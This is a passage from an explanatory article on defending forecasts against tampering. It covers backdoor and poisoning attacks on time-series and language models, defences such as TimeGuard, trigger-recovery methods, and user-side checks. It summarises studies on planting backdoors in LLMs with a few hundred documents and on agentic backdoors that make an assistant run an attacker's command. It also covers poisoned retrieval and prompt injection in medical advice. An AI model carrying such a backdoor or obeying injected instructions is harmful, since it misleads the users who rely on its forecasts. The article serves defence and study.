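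Liu and colleagues use the example of traffic jams predicted up to two and a half hours after the trigger to motivate their work. Their experiments used a seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast, which allows a delay of at most five steps, or 25 minutes in the traffic data. Even with this shorter delay, a test that covers only the first few forecast steps could miss the pattern.

It is more plausible that an attacker can alter the training data than insert the trigger into the live input, since many organisations train on archives that others publish or maintain. Tampering with 107 road sensors by hand at the same moment is impractical, so the attacker would need access to the feed that combines them. Someone with that access could also mislead an unpoisoned model with adversarial inputs, but a backdoor lets the attacker prepare the model's response in advance.

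### Thirteen defences tried on forecasts

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapted thirteen defences from classification to forecasting. Ten of them act on the training data, the training process or the finished model. The table shows how well these ten and the new method, TimeGuard, defended against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three types of neural network.

| Defence | Approach | Needs trusted clean data | Clean error | Attack error | Rating |
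|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.6 | 14.2 | |
| Spectral | Removes unusual examples | No | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 |
| TED | Removes unusual examples | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Removes unusual examples | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.513 |
| ABL | Unlearns examples that the model learns fastest | No | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Separates examples by training error | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.532 |
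| IMS | Reconstructs triggers and switches off weights | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 |
| NAD | Fine-tuning guided by a second model | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.600 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes idle units, then fine-tunes | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of its own | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | Trains on reliable channels | No | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |

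The rating combines the two errors, because a defence that simply ruins the model also raises the attack error:

rating = (1 + gain − cost) / 2

gain = 1 − (attack error without defence / attack error with defence)

cost = 1 − (clean error without defence / clean error with defence)

Negative gains and costs count as zero. For FEDformer, one of the three networks, TimeGuard raised the attack error from 10.760 to 41.232 and the clean error from 16.093 to 16.840. The gain is 1 − 10.760 / 41.232 = 0.739, the cost is 1 − 16.093 / 16.840 = 0.044, and the rating is (1 + 0.739 − 0.044) / 2 = 0.847. A defence gets 0.5 if it changes neither error or raises both by the same percentage. The ratings in the table are averages over the three networks, so they can't be calculated exactly from the average errors beside them.

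Spectral, TED and TED++ keep or discard whole training windows. In a poisoned window, about 70% of the channels are genuine and dominate whatever the filter measures. Discarding the window also discards the genuine readings. IMS searches for a trigger across all channels at once, so the version it finds is blurred.

ABL and ESTI use training error to detect poisoned examples. In image classification, a network often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so an unusually small error early in training is suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues found that in a forecasting network, the errors on poisoned and clean examples became similar within the first few passes through the data. They suggest that a continuous target gives the network less of a shortcut than a fixed label. Windows that contain only fragments of a trigger or pattern are also hard to learn, which makes the two groups even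 harder to tell apart by their errors.

The remaining three defences inspect each input while the model runs. One mixes the input with clean windows, another distorts it, and the third scales some of the model's weights. All three then measure how much the forecast changes. The best of them, TeCo, had an average AUC of 0.55. The AUC of IBD-PSC, which scales the weights, was often well below 0.5, meaning that it tended to rate triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would not solve the problem, because with FEDformer on PEMS03 its AUC was 0.28 for a random trigger but 0.63 for BackTime. The detectors also increased the time needed to process 200 PEMS03 inputs from 2.5 seconds to between 10 and 278 seconds.

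Trusted clean data helps some methods but not all, as TED, TED++, ESTI and IMS show. Fine-tuning worked better and needed only 5% of the training windows, roughly five weeks of a two-year archive. PDB did best of the existing defences. It adds a known signal to the training inputs and a known shift to their outcomes. At forecast time, it adds the signal again and subtracts the shift, so the defender's backdoor displaces the attacker's. Nguyen and colleagues had to give PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know, and PDB did much worse without this information.

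### Training on reliable channels

Nguyen and colleagues' method, TimeGuard, checks each channel of each window separately. If 107 of the 358 channels look suspicious, training uses only the forecast errors on the other 251. The suspicious readings remain in the input, but the model no longer learns to reproduce the pattern that follows them.

To find a reliable starting set without trusted data, TimeGuard applies two tests and keeps only the windows that pass both. For the first, it briefly trains a second network to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker designed only the forward link, from trigger to pattern, so poisoned channels tend to be harder to reconstruct. In each channel, the 20% of windows with the smallest reconstruction error pass.

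The second test looks for repetition. It compares the shape of each window with the 20 or 32 most similar windows of the same channel:

neighbour distance = average of (1 − correlation with each of the nearest windows)

The correlation gives most weight to steps near the boundary between past and future, where the trigger and pattern meet. The weight is 1 at the boundary, 0.61 two steps away, and 0.14 four steps away. Poisoned windows lie unusually close together because they share a pattern. The fifth of windows with the largest distances from the others passes.

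TimeGuard trains on this starting set for ten passes. Over the next 90, it gradually enlarges the set to half of the data. At each of these passes, it first selects the windows that differ most from the untrusted remainder, then admits those with the smallest training error. When Nguyen and colleagues selected by training error alone, the rating against BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.586. When they judged whole windows instead of channels, it fell to 0.507. Removing both starting tests only reduced it to 0.799.

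Nguyen and colleagues support the repetition test with a theorem about a simplified forecasting model. That model averages the outcomes in its training data, with more weight on examples that resemble the current input. For a triggered input,

distance from forecast to target ≤ (B × M × ε) / (P × e^(−γσ²)) + L × σ

P is the number of poisoned examples, B the number of unpoisoned ones, and σ the typical distance between the poisoned inputs and the triggered one. M limits how far the other outcomes lie from the target, and ε is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any unpoisoned one. γ describes how fast similarity falls with distance, and L how strongly the target depends on the input. Both terms shrink as σ shrinks, so a tight cluster of poisoned examples makes the backdoor reliable. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that an attack with widely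 spread examples must fail.

To check this, Nguyen and colleagues built a version of BackTime that avoids both signals by making the poisoned windows less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards. Without a defence, its attack error was 15.3, compared with 14.2 for ordinary BackTime, so the disguise weakened the attack only slightly. TimeGuard's rating fell from 0.808 to 0.744, which is still better than any older defence achieved against ordinary BackTime. An attacker who has studied TimeGuard for longer may do better.

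The results on the other datasets are less consistent. On ETTm1, which records seven variables at an electricity transformer, TimeGuard's average rating against BackTime was 0.652, almost the same as PDB's 0.648, and the clean error rose by 14%. With FEDformer, plain fine-tuning did better than TimeGuard on ETTm1 (0.687 vs. 0.582) and on the weather data (0.942 vs. 0.883), so fine-tuning is therefore also worth trying for a defender with a trusted set. On PEMS03, TimeGuard took about 56 minutes to train a model, compared with 36 minutes for ordinary training. It adds no delay at forecast time.

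Some of the ratings may also be too favorable. TimeGuard raised the attack error for a random trigger on PEMS03 to 104.7, although the clean models of Lin and colleagues were only about 36 away from a similar target. This suggests that some forecasts on triggered inputs were also far from the real traffic, even though the attacker no longer controlled them.

### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

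TimeGuard has to run during training, so it cannot help a buyer who receives only the finished model. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on this problem, which the European Space Agency and its partners ran from May to August 2025. Control centres forecast the readings that satellites send back and regularly retrain their models as conditions change, so an attacker has repeated chances to plant false data. A backdoor that keeps predicting faults could repeatedly put a spacecraft into safe mode.

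Participants received several years of clean satellite data, a clean model and 45 poisoned models, each with its own trigger. The organisers had made the poisoned models by training the clean one further. Each trigger consists of 75 steps in three channels, or 225 numbers that someone adds to the normal readings, and the poisoned model responds by forecasting a copy of it. The task was to reconstruct all 225 numbers for every model. The score for one trigger is

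score = average of min(|true value − reconstructed value| / range of the true trigger, 1)

Scores range from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 1 for the worst possible one. If a trigger's values go from −1 to 3, an error of 0.4 in one reconstructed value is divided by the range of 4 and adds 0.1 to the sum before averaging. The final score is the average over the triggers. The public ranking used a third of the triggers, and the organisers kept the other two thirds for the final ranking.

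A participant can get a low score without finding the trigger. Suppose a trigger affects only one of the three channels, and its values there have an average size of 0.3 times the range. A submission of all zeros would score 0.1. A fair comparison should include the score of this all-zero submission as a baseline.

The organisers' baseline method adapts Neural Cleanse, an older technique for image classifiers. It adjusts a candidate trigger step by step to change the forecast as much as possible, make the forecast follow the shape of the altered input, and make the trigger itself large. Kotowski and colleagues report that the method roughly recovers triggers once someone has chosen good settings, but needs too much manual work for practical use.

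Real buyers seldom have a clean version of the same model, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and they don't know how long the trigger is. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the competition covers only a few model designs. A recovered pattern may also be legitimate. Kotowski and colleagues give the example of a new sequence of commands to the satellite, to which a good model should respond. Someone who knows the spacecraft has to decide whether the pattern is legitimate.

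### A test procedure

No single method above is reliable enough to use alone, but they can be combined into a reasonable test:

1. Obtain a comparison model. If possible, train it on your own computers with data from a separate source. Training again on the same archive would reproduce any backdoor that the archive contains.
2. If the training data is available, calculate the neighbour distance for each channel and look at the tightest groups of similar windows. Many will be harmless, such as quiet nights with almost identical demand. A group deserves attention if an odd but small shape is always followed by the same unusual outcome.
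3. Search the suspect model for triggers, as in the space competition, and run the same search on the comparison model. Try individual channels as well as groups, several trigger lengths, and every step of the forecast, since the response may come late.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on trusted data. If its response to a candidate trigger disappears while its clean error stays the same, the response probably came from records that the trusted data does not support. That could be a backdoor or a rare real event.
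5. Show the remaining candidates to someone who knows the data, and check whether the pattern has ever occurred naturally.

The search in step 3 has to be systematic because random trials are very unlikely to find a trigger. Suppose a trigger spans four steps in ten channels, and the model reacts only if each of the 40 values falls within the right tenth of its range. A random trial then has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of success. Real backdoors may tolerate looser matches, but the odds remain very poor.

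A tester should also measure how often the search fails. A colleague can plant harmless triggers in 20 copies of the comparison model without telling the tester where they are. If the search finds all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This figure applies only to triggers like the planted ones, so it doesn't cover longer triggers, other channels or new designs.

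### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In their setting, the attacker trains the model and delivers it to the victim, as in BadTime.

In the first construction, the delivered program contains a hidden check for a digital signature, which proves who sent a message. The attacker makes tiny changes to an input so that its last digits form a valid signature, and the program then gives the output the attacker wants. Without the secret key, a tester who can only feed in inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input that reveals the hidden check. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption most internet security also relies on. A tester who can read the program may still notice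 the check.

The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who sees the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that begins by drawing many random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution and otherwise trains the model honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, although nobody has proved this. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple type of neural network, under a different assumption.

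These results concern classifiers, and the second construction does not cover the large networks in the experiments above. The signature check would work just as well in a forecasting program, provided the input has room for a few hundred hidden bits. A PEMS03 input of 12 steps from 358 sensors contains 4,296 readings, so changing the last digit of some of them would be enough. Seven daily demand figures in whole MWh have far less room, about 21 bits if the attacker can change each figure by at most 7 MWh without attracting attention.

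The proofs do not apply to an attacker who can only alter the training data, as in BackTime and TDBA. A supplier can therefore rule out both constructions by training the model on its own computers, with its own code and random numbers, but it still has to screen the archive.

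## Checking language models that make or support forecasts

A supplier can train a small demand model on its own computers, but not a large language model. A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of mostly public web pages. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones, and most of them keep their training data secret. An attacker can influence such a model's forecasts by publishing false text early enough for the developer to collect it as training data, or by placing it where the user's software will find it while looking up material for a question.

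### How language models produce forecasts

Suppose the town's largest factory, which uses 100 MWh a day, is in financial trouble, and the supplier wants to know how likely the factory is to close by the end of March. A typical forecasting system has the language model write search queries, fetches matching news articles, drops the irrelevant ones, and gives the model the rest and the question. The model answers with a probability. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the system usually repeats the question several times and takes the median answer. If the result is 10%, the supplier can lower its average forecast for April by 10 MWh a day.

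The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, ForecastBench, superforecasters (people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after an adjustment for question difficulty. The best models already scored better than the general public. Extending the trend, the institute estimated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these year-old scores probably understate current models' ability.

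Language models can also forecast by continuing a series of numbers. The software writes the past values as text, such as "1012, 998, 1040", and the model adds one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the forecast is recursive. The software usually collects several continuations and takes the median for each day.

### The 250-document experiment

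The largest published experiment on planted training text is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, training-set size and number of planted documents from three random starts,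 which made 72 models.

The planted documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. Anthropic explains the choice in its own summary of the work. Gibberish is easy to measure, and it shows up directly after the main training, whereas many other backdoors become measurable only after further training for a specific task. The measure is perplexity:

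perplexity = 1 / (typical probability of each token)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens in a text, so a perplexity of 100 means a typical probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger means the text is noticeably degraded. The table shows the results with 250 planted documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total.

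| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 500 documents, the rise at the end of training was between about 355 and 460 for every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model.

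In the experiment, 250 documents were enough for an attacker to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which trained on almost 22 times as much text. If the outcome depended on the percentage of poisoned text, the largest model would have required about 5,400. A developer who tolerates a fixed percentage of unchecked text therefore becomes less safe as the training set grows. In a set of 260 billion tokens, even a limit of 0.001% allows about 1,550 documents of the length used in the experiment.

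One plausible reason is that the trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so more clean text does not contradict what the model learns from the planted documents. In the screening example, by contrast, every genuine cold day pulls the fitted line's slope back towards its true value. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

In a second set of experiments, they tested how further training on clean data affects a backdoor. They took a half-trained public model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how densely they had mixed in the planted text. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general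 rule from them.

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning is the later and much smaller round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives realistic fine-tuning.

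The largest of these models is small by current standards, and Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Gibberish is also a crude effect that any user would notice. An attacker who wants a model to overrate the chance of factory closures by five percentage points, without a trigger, has to counteract all the accurate text on the subject. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to biased forecasts, where the number needed could be much higher.

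### From a web page to a training set

Souly and colleagues assumed that the planted documents reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments on other people's web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies. They then ran the copies through the filters that produced an open training set called Dolma 3:

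chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the share of planted comments that survive plain-text extraction, and the third is the share of those that pass the filters. At this rate, someone who wants 250 planted documents in the training set has to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, and many sites block automated comments in ways that archived pages do not show, so the true chance may be lower. They also tested only one set of filters. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the training data, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

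A campaign called Poison Fountain has attempted something similar in public since about the end of 2025. Its developer runs a web service that generates text and program code with deliberate errors. Website operators who don't want AI companies to collect their pages can redirect the companies' crawlers (automatic page-fetching programs) to this material. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 samples in August 2026, checked 322 of them by hand, and found a false fact, broken logic or a misused programming function in 68% of those they checked. Six language models given the same instructions agreed poorly to moderately with the human verdicts, so model developers can't simply delegate this screening to another model.

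A public filtering process kept 93.6% of the faulty code samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang and colleagues also tested the output of a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A trivial punctuation change raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters evidently check a document's form and barely check its accuracy.

There is much less evidence that the campaign has damaged a model. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from Poison Fountain and similar tools in Common Crawl, but only one page in FineWeb, a filtered training set, and that page came from a crawler trap. Some opponents of AI also doubt that these tools work. Of 43 online discussions with testable claims about them, 11 included the claim that the output gets past the filters, and 16 included the prediction that the filters will remove it.

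Comparing the total of 564 with the 250 documents in the laboratory is misleading, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain generates new material for every request, with errors in many directions, so much of their effect may cancel out, as noise does in a forecast. A model trained on enough of this material might become slightly less reliable in general. The planted documents would have to contain errors in the same direction to consistently bias one kind of forecast.

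### Plausible falsehoods and later training

In the best-known experiment with consistent false claims, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%, according to the central result as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They planted more than twice as many tokens as the 250-document experiment did and saw a much weaker effect, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

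The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot, and neither carefully worded prompts nor additional training on instructions repaired them. False articles in a copy of The Pile can affect only models trained on that copy, although a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital and medical school where members of the team work, gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

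The benchmarks probably missed the damage because an average score hardly changes when only a few answers are wrong, as with the year's MAE in the example of the single January forecast. Suppose five of 500 forecasting questions concern the attacker's target, all five events happen, and the poisoned model gives each a 60% probability instead of 90%. Its Brier score rises by only 0.0015, compared with the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main safety signal.

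Alber and colleagues did find a check that worked fairly well. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relation between them in a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. About four in five of its alarms were correct. A forecaster can use the same approach to check the facts behind a forecast, such as the factory's number of employees or the date of its last accounts. The forecaster has to check the probability itself in other ways, because no database contains the outcome of a future event.

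Developers usually train a model further after its initial training on web text, but this may not remove what an attacker planted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four kinds of behaviour in models with up to 7 billion parameters. One kind, false comparisons such as California being larger than Texas, needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the topic. The false comparisons and two of the three backdoors were still measurable after fine-tuning and preference training (which rewards the answers that people prefer). The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times as much text as in the 250 documents.

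Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and got a less alarming result. With 0.001% planted text, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank this difference from 11.2 to 2.3 percentage points, which is hard to tell from chance with only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies. In their smallest model, the largest share of planted text still shifted preferences by 7.4 points after fine-tuning.

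The same experiment gives some evidence that the count matters more than the percentage. Before fine-tuning, the 0.001% dose shifted the smallest model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. The largest had trained on 20 times as much text, so it had seen 20 times as many planted tokens, though it may also have learned better from each one.

Backdoors behave differently from these preferences. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an assistant run an attacker's command. It survived three further rounds of clean training and was stronger in larger models, but did not change scores on ordinary tests. With 0.1% planted text, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. With the other trigger and only 2,500 planted documents,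 the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. This is a much weaker effect than the well-known 250-document result, despite using ten times as many documents.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, clean preference training switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Across these studies, whether later training helps seems to depend on the behaviour, the model size, the amount of planted text and the training method. An outside user usually knows at most the first two.

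Some developers now have language models rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted false claims, so plausible falsehoods can survive this cleaning step.

### False text and altered numbers at forecast time

An attacker who can get an article into the search results does not need to wait for the next round of training. Suppose the system starts from a 10% chance that the factory will close, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then finds three articles reporting that the owner has stopped paying suppliers, and treats each as twice as likely to appear if a closure is coming:

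odds = (1 / 9) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 / 9, or a probability of 47%

If all three articles repeat a single report, they should count only once. The odds are then 2 to 9, a probability of 18%, which is still too high if someone invented the report. By counting the copies as independent evidence, the system lowers the expected demand for April by an extra 29 MWh a day.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested planted documents in systems that retrieve text before answering. Five false texts per question, added to a collection of millions, were enough to produce the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model only reads the few texts that the search ranks highest. The test questions had definite factual answers, and a forecasting system that weighs conflicting articles may be less affected.

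Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. The injected instructions produced unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials. According to the 2026 review of medical applications, such attacks during use are often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents.

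Researchers dispute how much planted news affects ordinary chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that have few human readers and republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

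Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts imitated users who wanted false content. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites where reliable sources had published little. This is only partly reassuring for forecasters, because a planted article has the most influence when there are few others on the subject. National elections get plenty of coverage, but a forecast about a factory in a small town may depend on two or three articles.

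Small changes to the input values can spoil the forecasts of language models that continue numerical series. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found such changes by querying the model, without access to its weights or training data. The changes caused much larger errors than random noise of the same size, in several language models and on several kinds of data.

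If an attacker can change each of the two inputs to the supplier's two-weight rule by at most 10 MWh, the forecast moves by at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 MWh. Nobody knows such a limit for a language model. A user can add random changes of up to 10 MWh to the series a few hundred times and record how far the forecast moves, but a deliberate attack would probably move it further than any random trial. Where a simple rule is nearly as accurate, its predictable response to altered inputs is a good reason to use it instead of the language model, or at least to run it alongside.

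### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have poisoned a language model's training data and then scored the model's forecasts against real outcomes. The 250-document experiment measured gibberish output, Alber and colleagues counted harmful medical answers, and Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences about companies. A model that assigns higher probabilities to sentences favoring Boeing over Airbus would plausibly also overestimate Boeing's chances of winning a contract, but nobody has tested this.

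We also do not know how many planted documents it would take to move a probability by a given amount, or whether accurate news retrieved at forecast time would correct the error. Retrieval could help a great deal, since a recent article about the contract should outweigh a vague preference from training. But it could also increase the error if the model gives more weight to articles that fit what it learned in training.

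Researchers could run this experiment without much difficulty. They would plant claims about a few companies or regions in a small model's training data, then test that model and a clean copy on the same several hundred questions, with and without retrieved news. A larger model would make the comparison more informative, because small models forecast badly even without poisoning.

### Checks a user can run

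A user who has only the finished model can vary the question, the retrieved text and the model, and compare the answers. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so each version needs several runs. Suppose answers to the factory question have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The average of ten answers has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. Only differences of more than about 4.5 points, or two standard errors, deserve attention.

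**Date limits on retrieval.** When a user tests the system on past events, the search should return only text that existed on the day of the forecast. Otherwise the model may read the outcome. The events must also be more recent than the model's training data. For a live question, the user can compare today's answer with one based only on articles that are at least a month old. If the probability has jumped from, say, 10% to 47%, the user can look for the cause in the recent articles. Publishers can put any date on an article, so a dated copy in an independent archive is better evidence of when it appeared. Common Crawl, for example, publishes its stored pages with an index. Date limits do not help against false articles that an attacker planted before the cutoff.

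**The user can remove sources one at a time**, repeating the forecast without each publisher in turn and once without any retrieved text. Removing single articles is not enough. In the factory example, the probability is still 31% after one of the three copies is removed, but it returns to 10% when all three are. Websites with the same owner or almost identical text should therefore count as one source. With eight such sources, the test takes ten versions of the question and 100 answers in total, which is practical for an important decision. A large drop shows only that the forecast depends on one source. That source may be an honest local newspaper with a scoop, so someone has to read the articles and, if possible, call the factory.

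**Paired questions** can reveal an unreliable forecaster. The probabilities that the factory will close and that it will stay open should add up to 100%, and a closure by March can't be more likely than a closure by June. But false answers can also be consistent, since a model can answer 47% and 53% and be wrong both times. Swapping names is a better test for planted preferences. The user describes the factory's finances, names first one owner and then another, and compares the answers. Graf and colleagues used a similar swap. A difference may reflect something true about the companies, so the user should also try invented names. The user can also have the retrieved articles reworded before they reach the model. If a faithful rewording changes the forecast sharply, the original may contain a trigger or a hidden instruction.

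**Comparing models from different developers** can reveal an outlier that needs an explanation, such as an answer of 45% when three other models answer 12%, 9% and 14%. The comparison should first be run without retrieval, because models that read the same false articles may make the same mistake. Even then, agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' training data may overlap. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open training sets, including FineWeb. Commercial developers don't disclose enough to show how far their data overlap, and some train their models partly on text that other models wrote. Four developers may therefore have collected the same planted page. A forecast by a person who knows the industry and hasn't seen the models' answers is a more independent comparison,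 as is a simple base rate, such as the share of similar factories that closed in the past ten years.

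## Verifying inputs and calculations at forecast time

A clean archive and a sound model can still produce a wrong forecast if someone alters today's readings or changes the calculation. These two kinds of tampering need different checks. When the supplier reruns Wednesday's forecast on a second computer, the result will differ if malware changed the calculation on the first. But if the meter reading was false, both computers will give the same wrong answer.

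### Altered observations in a weather model

GenCast, an AI weather model from Google, represents the atmosphere as a grid of values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities. It takes the two latest states of the grid, 12 hours apart, and forecasts the next one by turning random numbers into a plausible weather map in 40 small steps. The forecast is recursive because each result becomes an input for the following 12 hours.

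Instruments are rarely located exactly at grid points, so weather services combine the observations with a short forecast from the previous state, a calculation called data assimilation. The difference between the short forecast and the resulting grid values is the background error, which indicates how uncertain those values normally are.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) looked for harmful changes that are small compared with this uncertainty. They drew 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous and picked a random time in 2022 for each. They used GenCast's weights to calculate which changes to the grid would produce a forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. They capped the standard deviation of the changes at 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. Because about 100 satellites feed the European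 forecasting system, they considered these changes smaller than those the operator of a single satellite could introduce.

A forecast counted as extreme if it was further from the seasonal normal than 99% of the largest departures in each year. The table gives the average noise needed to reach that threshold, the effect at the full 0.25%, and the share of attacks that a statistical test detected.

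| Forecast quantity | Noise needed for a false extreme | Increase at 0.25% noise | Found by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 12-hour average | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

When Imgrund and colleagues describe this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, the percentage comes from the size of the changes, not the number of values changed. Their attack could change values all over the globe, each by a tiny amount. Because the cap applies to the standard deviation over the whole grid, an attacker could also concentrate the changes. By altering only one grid point in 1,000, they could make each change about 32 times as large, which is still only 8% of the background error.

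They also tried to hide real events, altering the grid two and a half days before each one peaked. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in 2020, the rain disappeared from the target region. The maps for the hours in between showed the storm raining itself out over the sea, which a forecaster would have found believable. The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 removed too much heat, even outside the target area. It left temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any meteorologist would question during a heat wave. For Hurricane Katrina (2005), they moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans without removing the storm.

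### Why the test found so few attacks

Independent noises add up by their squares, so a small noise almost vanishes beside a large one. Suppose the town's meter readings scatter with a standard deviation of 30 MWh and an attacker adds random changes with a standard deviation of 3 MWh:

total standard deviation = √(30² + 3²) = 30.15 MWh

The standard deviation measured from two years of daily readings varies by about 0.8 MWh through chance alone. An analyst would need about 180,000 days of data to clearly detect an increase of 0.15 MWh.

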